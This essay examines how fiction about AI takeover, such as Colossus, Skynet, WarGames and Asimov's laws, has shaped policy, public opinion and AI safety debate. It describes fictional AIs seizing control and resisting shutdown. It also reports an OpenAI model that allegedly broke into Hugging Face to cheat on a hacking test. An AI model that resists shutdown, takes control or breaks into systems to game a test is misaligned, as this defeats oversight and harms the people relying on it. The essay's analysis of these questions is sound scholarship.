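Colossus and Skynet warn of different dangers, so answering one warning doesn't answer the other. If a laboratory proved that its AI would never try to wipe out humanity, that would address a worry about Skynet but not one about Colossus, which already intends to keep humanity going. Someone might also argue that people should accept rule by a machine if it really ended war and disease. That argument may be wrong, but it responds to the warning about Colossus. It doesn't apply to Skynet, which offers people only death.

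The warnings do overlap at the start of both stories, when officials give a computer control of nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* uses Skynet to argue for laws that keep humans in nuclear decisions. Such laws would block either plot, but they would do much less about an AI that gained authority by running an economy well, as Asimov's Machines did.

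Because Colossus offers something in return for obedience, writers can cite it for opposite purposes. Savino (2023), in *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, cites Jones's book as an early warning about all-powerful AI. Gizmodo, reporting on a 2018 paper about AI and nuclear war from the research organization RAND, named the film, along with *WarGames*, as a case in which AI protects us from ourselves. Colossus would describe itself the same way, but this description leaves out the destroyed town and the executions, which make the example less reassuring.

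The Sci-fi Interfaces review calls Colossus a brutal dictator, but takes its case more seriously than most critics do. By the review's figures, wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people, so a computer that only counted lives would sacrifice a million to end war permanently. The review faults Colossus for demanding obedience without explaining its forecasts and for killing people who refused. It also notes that the real Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange or a computer dictator, and gives some of the credit to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false.

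Petrov's case is a good answer to the president's speech, because the machine made the mistake and a person caught it. The peaceful end of the Cold War is weaker evidence, because people can survive a large risk by luck, and the review itself says they only narrowly survived.

Nobody in the film tests Colossus's claim that it will save millions, and the story ends before Colossus delivers any of the benefits. Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, when a sect worships the computer and Forbin's old colleagues are still among those who want to get rid of it. The book is a better guide than the film to whether the peace was worth having.

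### "Evil robots", "it woke up" and "pull the plug"

"Evil robots" is a poor description of either machine. Colossus is a computer installation under a mountain, and it relies on people to do its killing by hand. Pynadath calls it well-intentioned, despite his column's title. Skynet does build robots, but it causes most of the deaths with missiles that people had already built. The most famous robot in the series spends the second film protecting a child because it is programmed to. An official's promise never to build armed robots would not rule out the central decision in both stories, which is to give a computer control of the weapons.

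Skynet becomes self-aware in the 1991 version, so the summary "It woke up and hated us" is partly right, but only about that film. Even there, Skynet attacks after people try to shut it down. Reese says it saw people as a threat, which is different from hating them. The plot of *Colossus* does not depend on whether the computer is conscious, and the president boasts that it cannot hate. A company that reassured the public by saying its AI had no feelings would be repeating his mistake.

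In the RAND paper *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) make a related complaint about popular fiction. They say AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling a weapon, let alone becoming self-aware. For instance, a government that believed AI could locate its hidden missiles might feel pressure to use them before it lost them. Neither Skynet nor Colossus would help anyone anticipate that danger.

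In both films, trying to "just pull the plug" leads to disaster, which people who suggest it have usually forgotten. When the American and Soviet leaders disconnect Colossus from its Soviet counterpart, the computers destroy a town. Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to turn it off. But both machines already control missiles, so the films don't show that turning off an AI without such weapons would be useless. They may also understate how hard it would be for a machine to prevent resistance. Data Skeptic, a data science podcast, says in its discussion of *Colossus* that a dictatorial AI would have to use a lot of its computing power to predict the many ways people might try to unplug it. Colossus has to watch only a few plotters, probably in part because of the film's budget.

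Recent uses of the name "Skynet" are often just as loose. Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" has become shorthand for July 22, 2026, and for the OpenAI model that cheated on its hacking test by breaking into the AI firm Hugging Face. They add that the Skynet of the films is not imminent. Colossus is a closer parallel to the incident, since it too pursued an assigned task by means its makers had not approved. But nobody had given the OpenAI model weapons or authority over anyone.

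They also mention a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the name Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine the suggested targets independently. Critics can doubt how carefully the analysts do this, but that dispute is about how officers use a machine's recommendations, whereas Skynet acts without any officers.

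Campo asks whether the world is "on the verge of Skynet" because a British team found that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of its scenarios. That result is alarming, but the models used the weapons against an opponent, whereas Reese described a machine that stopped distinguishing between the opponent and its own side.

### What James Cameron says he warned about

James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote the first two Terminator films, has linked them to real AI. "I warned you guys in 1984!" he said in a 2023 television interview quoted in GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI*. "And you didn't listen." He called the use of AI as a weapon the biggest danger. He expected something like a nuclear arms race, in which each side builds the technology because the other will. Computers might then fight a war too fast for humans to intervene or de-escalate. He thought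 that companies seeking market share were teaching AI greed and that militaries were teaching it paranoia.

Kellman and Bahr doubt that Cameron was really giving a warning at the time. According to legend, they write, the idea for *The Terminator* came from a fever dream during an illness. That may help explain where the film started, but it explains little of what he put into it. Reese's speech does describe people trusting a computer with their defenses, though it is a very short part of the film, most of which is a chase. The warning Cameron describes now is much easier to find in the 1991 film, with its crewless bombers and panicking operators.

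Cameron returned to the subject in a 2024 video, saying that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing", and again in an interview with Rolling Stone in August 2025. By then he had joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, and Newser's *James Cameron Warns of 'Terminator-Style Apocalypse'* (2025) notes that he is open to using AI in his own filmmaking. He objects to combining AI with weapons, and none of these remarks is about a machine that takes over and governs.

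Cameron said in the Rolling Stone interview, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if countries connected AI to weapons, including nuclear ones. He said that decisions in such a war might have to be made so fast that only a superintelligence could make them. He hoped people would be smart enough to keep a human in the loop, but added that humans are fallible too and have come close to starting a nuclear war by mistake. He said he didn't know the answer. The president in *Colossus* shares his worry about human error and concludes that a machine should control the missiles.

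## 1983 to 2026: governments cite fictional machines, and studies test the effect

Presidents, ministries and parliaments also cite fictional machines, and news reports often credit a film or story with the policy that followed it. Checking such a claim requires finding out what officials were doing before anyone mentioned the story. The best-documented case involves *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which the American military gives a computer control of its missiles, as it does in *Colossus*.

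### Reagan and *WarGames*

At the start of *WarGames*, a drill shows that many officers will not turn their launch keys, so the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager looking for new video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and comes close to launching real missiles, but it stops once it learns that neither side can win.

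*WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail, while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

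Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a computer security directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It warned that foreign nations were already exploiting electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It also put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of reviewing security standards for government systems.

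The film prompted Reagan's question, which led to Vessey's inquiry, but it is less clear how much the film influenced the directive. The CIA later released an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with an internal routing sheet dated September 7, 1983. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 Carter directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29 and received a draft prepared by the NSA. The CIA official who wrote the sheet did not mention a film, but noted that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial.

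Related work was further along. The memorandum accompanying the White House's *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) is dated June 13, five days after Reagan asked his question and, by Kaplan's dates, before Vessey answered it. Congress was also interested in the subject. In testimony about NSDD-145, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, cited an April 1984 House subcommittee report on computer security and privacy.

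The government would therefore probably have revised Carter's directive without *WarGames*. The film may explain why computers became part of the revision that summer, since Reagan had asked about break-ins and the wider draft appeared within three months. But the NSA also had a motive to widen the draft, because it would gain authority. The directive also gives a technical reason, that the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was starting to disappear.

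Kaplan also shows that the film's screenwriters asked an expert whether the military really left its computers open to public telephone lines. The idea came from a hacker friend, who had told them about software that dials every number in an area code to find other computers. They went to see Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and roam through its files. Ware had helped design software for the real computer at the air defense command, and he told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home on weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who worked out the answer to Reagan's question and became the main author of NSDD-145, was an old friend of Ware's. Latham also knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned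 that other countries could do the same to the United States.

Reagan's response to *WarGames* is a good example of how an official can use a story without treating it as evidence. He asked Vessey, who could find out, whether the film's scenario was possible. Vessey based his answer on what the Pentagon and the NSA knew about real computers.

The directive addresses outsiders getting into computers, but not the decision that opens the film, to take officers out of the launch process. A writer in The Washington Times (2018) who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan called *WarGames* the only one known to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, and wanted Donald Trump to see it before meeting Kim Jong-un. The writer used the film as a warning about nuclear war and said its computer "goes haywire". That phrase is slightly inaccurate, because the computer does what its designers built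 it to do, which is to play war games and try to win them.

Even this relatively strong case of influence did not last in its original form. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to the directive because it gave a role in protecting private computers to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and he got a law passed that overrode it.

### South Korea and Britain take up Asimov

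In 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced it was drafting a Robot Ethics Charter. Reuters reported that the charter would probably follow Asimov's Three Laws, which has made it a popular example of science fiction turning into policy.

However, the reports describe a plan, so they cannot show what the finished text would take from Asimov. They also disagree about who was writing it. Reuters described a 12-member task force of scientists, doctors and psychologists, while the BBC (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. The economic motive is better documented. The government had named robotics as a key driver of growth, and according to Reuters it was spending $80 million a year on robot research. A country planning to sell robots to households would want rules for them even without Asimov's fiction.

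The Korean plan also went beyond the Three Laws, because its charter would protect robots from abuse by people. Susan Leigh Anderson criticized the laws for lacking this protection. Reuters summarized the First Law as a rule that robots should refrain from attacking humans. That summary leaves out the clause about inaction, which leads Asimov's Machines to take over the world economy.

Three years later, in September 2010, two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the rules the group wrote, which first appeared online in 2011. The group thought Asimov's laws were too prominent to leave out of any discussion of robot governance, but rejected them for three reasons. Asimov wrote them as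 fictional devices. They don't work in practice, since a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm. Most importantly, the laws apply to robots, when the people who design and use robots should be the ones subject to law.

Their own five rules run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
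2. People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first rule permits robots built to kill, which the First Law forbids. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build "self-defence" into a robot, so the new rules have no real counterpart to the Third Law. For the fifth rule, the group compared robots to cars, whose keepers had to register in Britain, and to cats and dogs, whose owners did not. It preferred the comparison with cars because people injured by a robot would need to know whom to sue.

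Asimov influenced the form of the document, but its substance came from product safety, privacy and liability. The group wrote numbered rules for robotics like his and, while drafting them, added a "0th" rule about the good that robots could do, which it later moved to a separate list of messages. One of these messages commits roboticists to contacting journalists who publish mistaken accounts of their work, which suggests how much the group worried about how the public saw robots.

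Boden and colleagues go too far when they write that people or robots in Asimov's stories could always get around the laws. Many of the plots are instead about robots that follow the laws too faithfully. The main objection, that the laws address the wrong party, doesn't need this claim. The principles also had some practical effect, because they became part of BS 8611, a 2016 British Standard on the ethical design of robots.

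### The European Parliament reads the laws as duties for people

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. The first of its recitals, the opening clauses that give the reasons for the resolution, names Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek, the Czech writer who introduced the word "robot". A later recital says that Asimov's laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

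The European Parliament knowingly moved the laws' duties from the robot to people, much as Robin Murphy and David Woods had done in 2009. An earlier draft was closer to the fiction. It applied this reading only "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware, which implied that the laws might one day bind the robots themselves. The final version omits those words. The Parliament's reason about machine code is weaker now that laboratories give robots' AI models rules in ordinary language, but a legislature can hold manufacturers responsible regardless of what a robot can read.

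A footnote in the resolution quotes the Three Laws and dates "Runaround" to 1943, a year late. It then adds the Zeroth Law, that a robot may not harm humanity, without a source or comment. In *Robots and Empire*, this law gives robots a reason to make decisions for whole populations without asking them, which conflicts with the resolution's statement that it is essential for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". A member of the Parliament who knew only the footnote would have no reason to notice the conflict, because the law sounds harmless as a duty for manufacturers.

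The practical parts of the resolution draw little on Asimov. They concern registration, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and the limits of a 1985 directive on defective products. The directive requires an injured person to prove that the product had a defect, which the Parliament thought would be difficult when a robot learns from experience and behaves in ways its maker did not foresee. In an annex, the Parliament asks designers to include kill switches, which Colossus lacks, but it cites no story as the source of the idea.

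The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. This proposal is in tension with the Parliament's reading of Asimov's laws. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament says that responsibility must lie with a human, at least for now. Murphy and Woods had warned that blaming the robot would give its makers an excuse, and a critic could raise the same objection to this proposal.

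The resolution was a request that the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). That article puts the vote at 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Either count is a comfortable majority, but members were voting on dozens of provisions, so the totals don't show how many of them cared about the recital that mentions Asimov.

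### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film would have given Biden "plenty more to worry about".

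Reed assumes that Biden was already concerned, and the rest of the article supports him. Biden's science advisers had devoted two meetings to AI, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more. He had met technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could fake an entire conversation from three seconds of a person's voice. The dates also support Reed's account. The film opened in American cinemas on July 12, and by July 21 the administration was already developing an executive order, according to the fact sheet for the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

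Other outlets treated the anecdote as an explanation for Biden's order. The political scientist Daniel Drezner collected their headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. Entertainment Weekly said Biden had signed the order "after watching new Mission: Impossible movie", and the AV Club wrote that he had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing it. Drezner has written a book on zombies and international relations, so he is not hostile to the idea that popular culture matters. But he found that none of these articles had any information about the order beyond what the Associated Press had published.

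He is a little hard on some of the headline writers. Deadline said that Biden's concern "grew" after the film, which is a fair paraphrase of Reed. The AV Club's version is wrong, given the months of meetings.

The order has little in common with the submarine scene. It required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, told a federal agency to write safety standards, and asked for guidance on labeling and watermarking AI-generated content. According to the Associated Press, Biden made labeling a priority because of fake images and sounds. The Entity imitates a colleague's voice to mislead the hero, so the film may have added to Biden's worry about them, but he had already seen real demonstrations of such fakes. Drezner guesses that the fakes affected Biden more and that the film affected Reed more.

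### The campaign against killer robots

The Reagan and Biden cases each involved one official who saw one film. The campaign to ban autonomous weapons raised the broader question of whether decades of films had made a whole population afraid of a technology.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. In May 2014 governments discussed such weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. According to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave differing views and delegates from 87 countries spoke. Its author, the political scientist Charli Carpenter, attended and photographed some of the science fiction imagery on display.

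Supporters of the weapons accused the campaign of using such imagery to frighten the public. Carpenter responded partly by attributing most of the references to journalists and independent bloggers, and fewer to the campaign groups, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a post she wrote while studying the debate. The campaigners did use some. The bibliography of her later study lists two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, one about *RoboCop* and another titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaign's name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also evokes some of this imagery.

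The delegates in Geneva disagreed over whether a machine should be allowed to choose targets after a government's officers had decided to send the weapons. Press pictures of Terminators are misleading because these weapons, unlike Skynet, would fight for a government.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed campaign events. She did so because scholars of international relations often claimed that popular culture affects policy but rarely checked the claim by observing people at work. Her method is well suited to finding out how campaigners talk, why they pick an image and what they think it does for them. It can't show how a delegate in Geneva would have behaved if James Cameron's films didn't exist, because there is no such meeting to compare.

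It did let her notice uses of fiction that a survey would miss. In the blog post she suggested that the silliness of science fiction references can make an argument less tense. People who disagree about matters of life and death can laugh together at a joke about robots and briefly feel that they belong to the same group of nerds. If she is right, a delegate who mentions Skynet may be trying to calm the discussion.

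Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, had already doubted that films were the main source of public concern. Hollywood offers many kinds of armed robot, some sympathetic, so she asked why the robot uprising had become the standard image. She suspected that people were already uneasy about machines killing on their own judgment and cited stories like *The Terminator* to express that fear.

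### An experiment on a thousand Americans

Ed Finn argued in The New York Times that stories about killer robots are dangerous because they influence decisions about real systems. Other scholars proposed that fiction does this by giving people "synthetic experiences" that train them to think differently about the world. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested these ideas, partly in response to Finn, in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018), and summarized the paper for Good Authority, a political science site.

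Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They also asked which films and series respondents had seen from a list of popular titles, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions just before giving their opinions, which reminded them of science fiction, and the other half answered them afterward. The researchers also tested whether attitudes differed when the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

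Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and among the heaviest viewers the reminder strengthened that opposition. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and only a few mentioned science fiction.

The result counts against the accusation that the campaign won public support with a scary name, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of films in general. With about 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance can produce a gap of around six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also tested only a reminder, which is much milder than a lifetime of watching films. A 2016 CBS News survey found that only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of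 several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If most people in both halves already knew the films, the comparison could not show what they would have thought without them.

The films may not have caused heavy viewers' greater opposition to armed robots, since whatever drew those viewers to science fiction might also have made them wary of such robots. The stronger reaction among fans who were reminded of the films is better evidence that the stories had some effect, because the researchers decided who got the film questions first. That result still depends on a small part of the sample, so it would be worth repeating with a larger group of fans.

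Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. The written answers fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because people don't always know where their worries came from and may be embarrassed to tell a pollster that a film frightened them. Young and Carpenter count themselves among the fans whom stories may have influenced.

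If many fans work on the policy or build the machines, an effect on them could matter out of proportion to their number. Researchers have studied that possibility separately by interviewing AI researchers about what they read. The 1,000 Americans were a sample of the public, so their answers are weak evidence of how diplomats or engineers respond.

### What large surveys found

In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey that presented people in Britain with eight common narratives about AI. Most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement, according to a summary in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The survey is useful for comparing reactions to different imagined futures. But because the researchers supplied the stories, a worried answer does not show that the respondent had already been thinking about the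 scenario or had got it from a novel or film.

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, instead let people describe AI for themselves. In July 2019 they and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States, with 1,000 to 1,503 in each country. They asked what feelings or emotions people associated with AI, without defining it, and professional coders sorted the answers into 92 categories, one of which was "AI takes over". The researchers then grouped the common answers under four headings: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. The frequency of each kind of answer varied by country.

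The largest group of respondents thought AI's overall effect on society could turn out good or bad. They had hopes for health care and worries about privacy and jobs. These mixed views are far from either terror inspired by Skynet or eagerness to live under the Minds.

Other polls that Kelley and colleagues collected also make it hard to blame films for a general fear of AI. In a 2018 Gallup survey, 76 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, although most had presumably seen a film in which it does not. Studies of newspaper coverage found more optimism than pessimism. However, 58 percent of respondents in another American survey said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media. That figure does not separate fiction from other content, so it is a poor measure of fiction's influence. Americans might also have been more hopeful without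 the films, but none of these polls could detect that.

The samples also have limits. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria tend to overrepresent people in cities, and they warn that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please. Both surveys came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so many respondents were describing something they had mostly heard about. People who now use a chatbot every day can draw on that experience as well as on films.

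People may also want regulation for reasons unrelated to a story. Kelley and colleagues cite one survey in which 82 percent of Americans said that AI and robots need careful management, and another in which 88 percent of Europeans said something similar. A politician could cite either figure when proposing a law. But to credit *The Terminator* with that law, a historian would need the kind of evidence that exists for *WarGames*, where dated drafts and the recollections of people who were present show who asked for what, and when.

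## 2001 to 2025: safety researchers argue over evidence from fiction

AI safety researchers have mostly asked whether a film or novel gives anyone a good reason to change an estimate of what AI will do. Nick Bostrom raised the question in a paper he first drafted in 2001, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer in 2007. Both thought people infer far too much from fiction. By 2025, though, Yudkowsky had co-written an extinction story, and other safety researchers had published one that Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

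### Good-story bias

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently ruin its prospects, and considered why people might misjudge them. He noted that much of what people hear about the future comes from television, films and novels. If those sources shape what feels realistic, people will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, which he called "good-story bias". His example was humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nobody to replace it. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but he suggested that films rarely show it because "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

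How likely a story is to come true has very little effect on whether it reaches an audience. A screenwriter needs a conflict that lasts two hours, an enemy that can be shown on screen and a hero whose choices matter. A studio then picks the scripts it expects to sell, and viewers remember the most exciting of those. The plot has to be believable only while they are watching, which is easy to achieve. A screenwriter would reject a story in which an AI wins in an afternoon, before anyone notices, because it leaves the hero with nothing to do.

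To correct for good-story bias, Bostrom proposed believing a little more in boring possibilities and a little less in dramatic ones. A boring possibility could still be catastrophic, and in his own example everyone dies. He thought the correction might even raise the estimated total risk of extinction, because people dismiss disasters that don't appear in films. Someone who cites the bias only to dismiss worries about AI therefore ignores half of the correction, which is to take undramatic disasters more seriously.

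He was careful not to overstate what he knew. He began the argument with "Suppose" and called the psychology of risk perception a messy field. Young and Carpenter's later survey experiment on killer robots suggests that the bias would be hard to measure.

### Yudkowsky's case against starting from a film

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people answered that he must mean something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Tired of this conversation, he replied that he tried not to generalize from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He made the full argument in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

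Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that nobody mistakes the films for prophecy. People who had seen *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997. But when he suggests building a very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film, as if the film were a historical case. Such examples come to mind easily whether or not they happened.

Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much smarter, because a character with advanced implants in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

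His second complaint is that stories can't express uncertainty. He parodies a novel that tries to, giving its hero a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. A real novelist has to pick one weapon, and the book's title then groups hundreds of such choices as if they were one idea.

Yudkowsky's most original point is that fiction can bias an inquiry before anyone weighs the evidence. Information theorists use bits to measure how much information it takes to single out one possibility. Each bit halves the field, so 20 bits can pick one possibility out of about a million. Yudkowsky supposes that a future as specific as *The Matrix* would take 100 bits to identify. A person who starts by asking whether AIs will put humans into capsules has skipped 98 of those bits, which would normally have narrowed the field to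 four candidates. Even if the person then investigates carefully, they are investigating a possibility that a screenwriter chose.

*The Matrix* also influences what people argue about. It makes them think of two armies, so they discuss which would win rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much its behavior might depend on how its makers build it.

Critics soon noticed this attitude. Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post hostile to such futurists, relayed a reader's complaint that they had begun dismissing all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. Yudkowsky's view was close to this, but he accepted that a novelist's decision to write a character a certain way may reflect an honest forecast, and he was willing to give it whatever weight that forecast deserved.

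### How much a novel should change a belief

Probability theory can quantify a story's weight as evidence. A novel about a robot revolt is evidence that such revolts are likely only if novelists would be more inclined to write it in a world where revolts are likely than in one where they are unlikely.

A reader might think there is a 10 percent chance that revolts are likely. Of 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything the reader knows, revolts would then be likely in 100 and unlikely in 900. If the novelist has a 50 percent chance of writing the book in either kind of world, the book exists in 50 of the 100 and 450 of the 900. Revolts are likely in 50 of the 500 worlds where the book exists, so finding it leaves the reader's estimate at 10 percent.

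Now give the novelist a slight feel for the truth, with a 0.6 chance of writing the book where revolts are likely and 0.5 where they aren't. The book then exists in 60 worlds of the first kind and 450 of the second:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 11.8 percent

So the reader should go from 10 percent to about 11.8, and the quality of the prose makes no difference.

Writers have produced hundreds of these stories, but ten stories with a common cause may be hardly stronger evidence than one. Novelists read each other and sell to the same public, and a studio that has seen *The Terminator* make money will order more films about dangerous robots whatever the real danger is. If ten novelists with the same slight feel for the truth had worked independently, their books would raise the reader's estimate from 10 percent to about 41 percent.

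Detail causes a separate problem, because each added event makes a story richer but less likely. Suppose a plot has five steps: a company builds a very capable AI, the AI acquires a goal nobody intended, it conceals the goal, it gets control of something dangerous, and nobody stops it in time. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole plot is only about 33 percent likely (0.8⁵). Each step seems likely, so a reader can easily finish the book thinking that the whole plot is likely too.

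That figure covers only one route, however. An AI might reach the same ending without concealing anything, and the chances of the different routes add up. The low probability of Skynet's exact history is therefore poor evidence that people will keep control of AI.

### What fiction is still good for

The objection is about probability, so it does little to weaken a story that works as a thought experiment, like the contradictory orders that expose a gap in Asimov's Second Law. In a similar thought experiment in Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Readers can check that the request didn't rule this out.

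A story can also show that something is conceivable, although this use of fiction holds up only in a weaker form. *Colossus* is a good answer to the claim that a machine would need to hate people before it took power, because the plot makes sense without hatred. But audiences can also follow stories about time travel, and a novelist may leave out whatever would have stopped the plot in reality. Conceivability is at most a reason to examine an idea more closely, and Yudkowsky would add that there is as much reason to examine many ideas that have never appeared in a film.

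Fiction is most useful for making an argument vivid, but this use is also the easiest to abuse. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, on a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down protesters and members of Congress. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that the Swiss defense department saw the film and built such a drone to test whether it could be done. The evidence that the weapon is feasible came from that drone. The film gave people a reason to check, but it would have looked just as convincing if the Swiss had failed.

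### The Terminator quarrel

Russell had been trying to get the public to take AI seriously for some years by then. In 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. The article opened with a new Johnny Depp film and said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be the worst mistake in history.

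Their argument did not depend on the film. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They also warned that such a change could happen differently than it does in the film.

In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) complained that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". The Future of Life Institute, which he led, had published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Within a day, media reports had described the letter as apocalyptic and as a warning of a robot uprising.

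The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that the usual picture of an armed robot wrongly suggests that the danger comes from consciousness, evil and robots. An AI with the wrong goals could do enormous harm without hating people, just as people who build a dam over an anthill don't hate ants, and it would need only an internet connection. The institute's reading list, however, recommends an e-book partly for a Terminator scenario "more plausible than the movie version".

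Russell told Fortson that he eventually made it a rule to refuse interviews "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". The rule didn't always work, and a newspaper had just illustrated a review of his book with a Terminator. Teemu Roos, a Finnish AI researcher, gives reporters a similar warning in the University of Helsinki's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*. He compares AI to the economy, another abstract subject, which editors illustrate by showing the people it affects.

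Researchers who disliked the pictures disagreed about what was wrong with them. Tegmark and Russell thought they made a real danger look silly. In BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs*, from 2019, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook worried instead that the films would make people afraid of something unreal. "The reality is, that's not going to happen," he said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that the field was very far from superintelligence and that the best systems couldn't even control the body of a mouse. Six years later, after AI had become far more capable, he was recommending that people read a scenario in which AI may kill nearly everyone.

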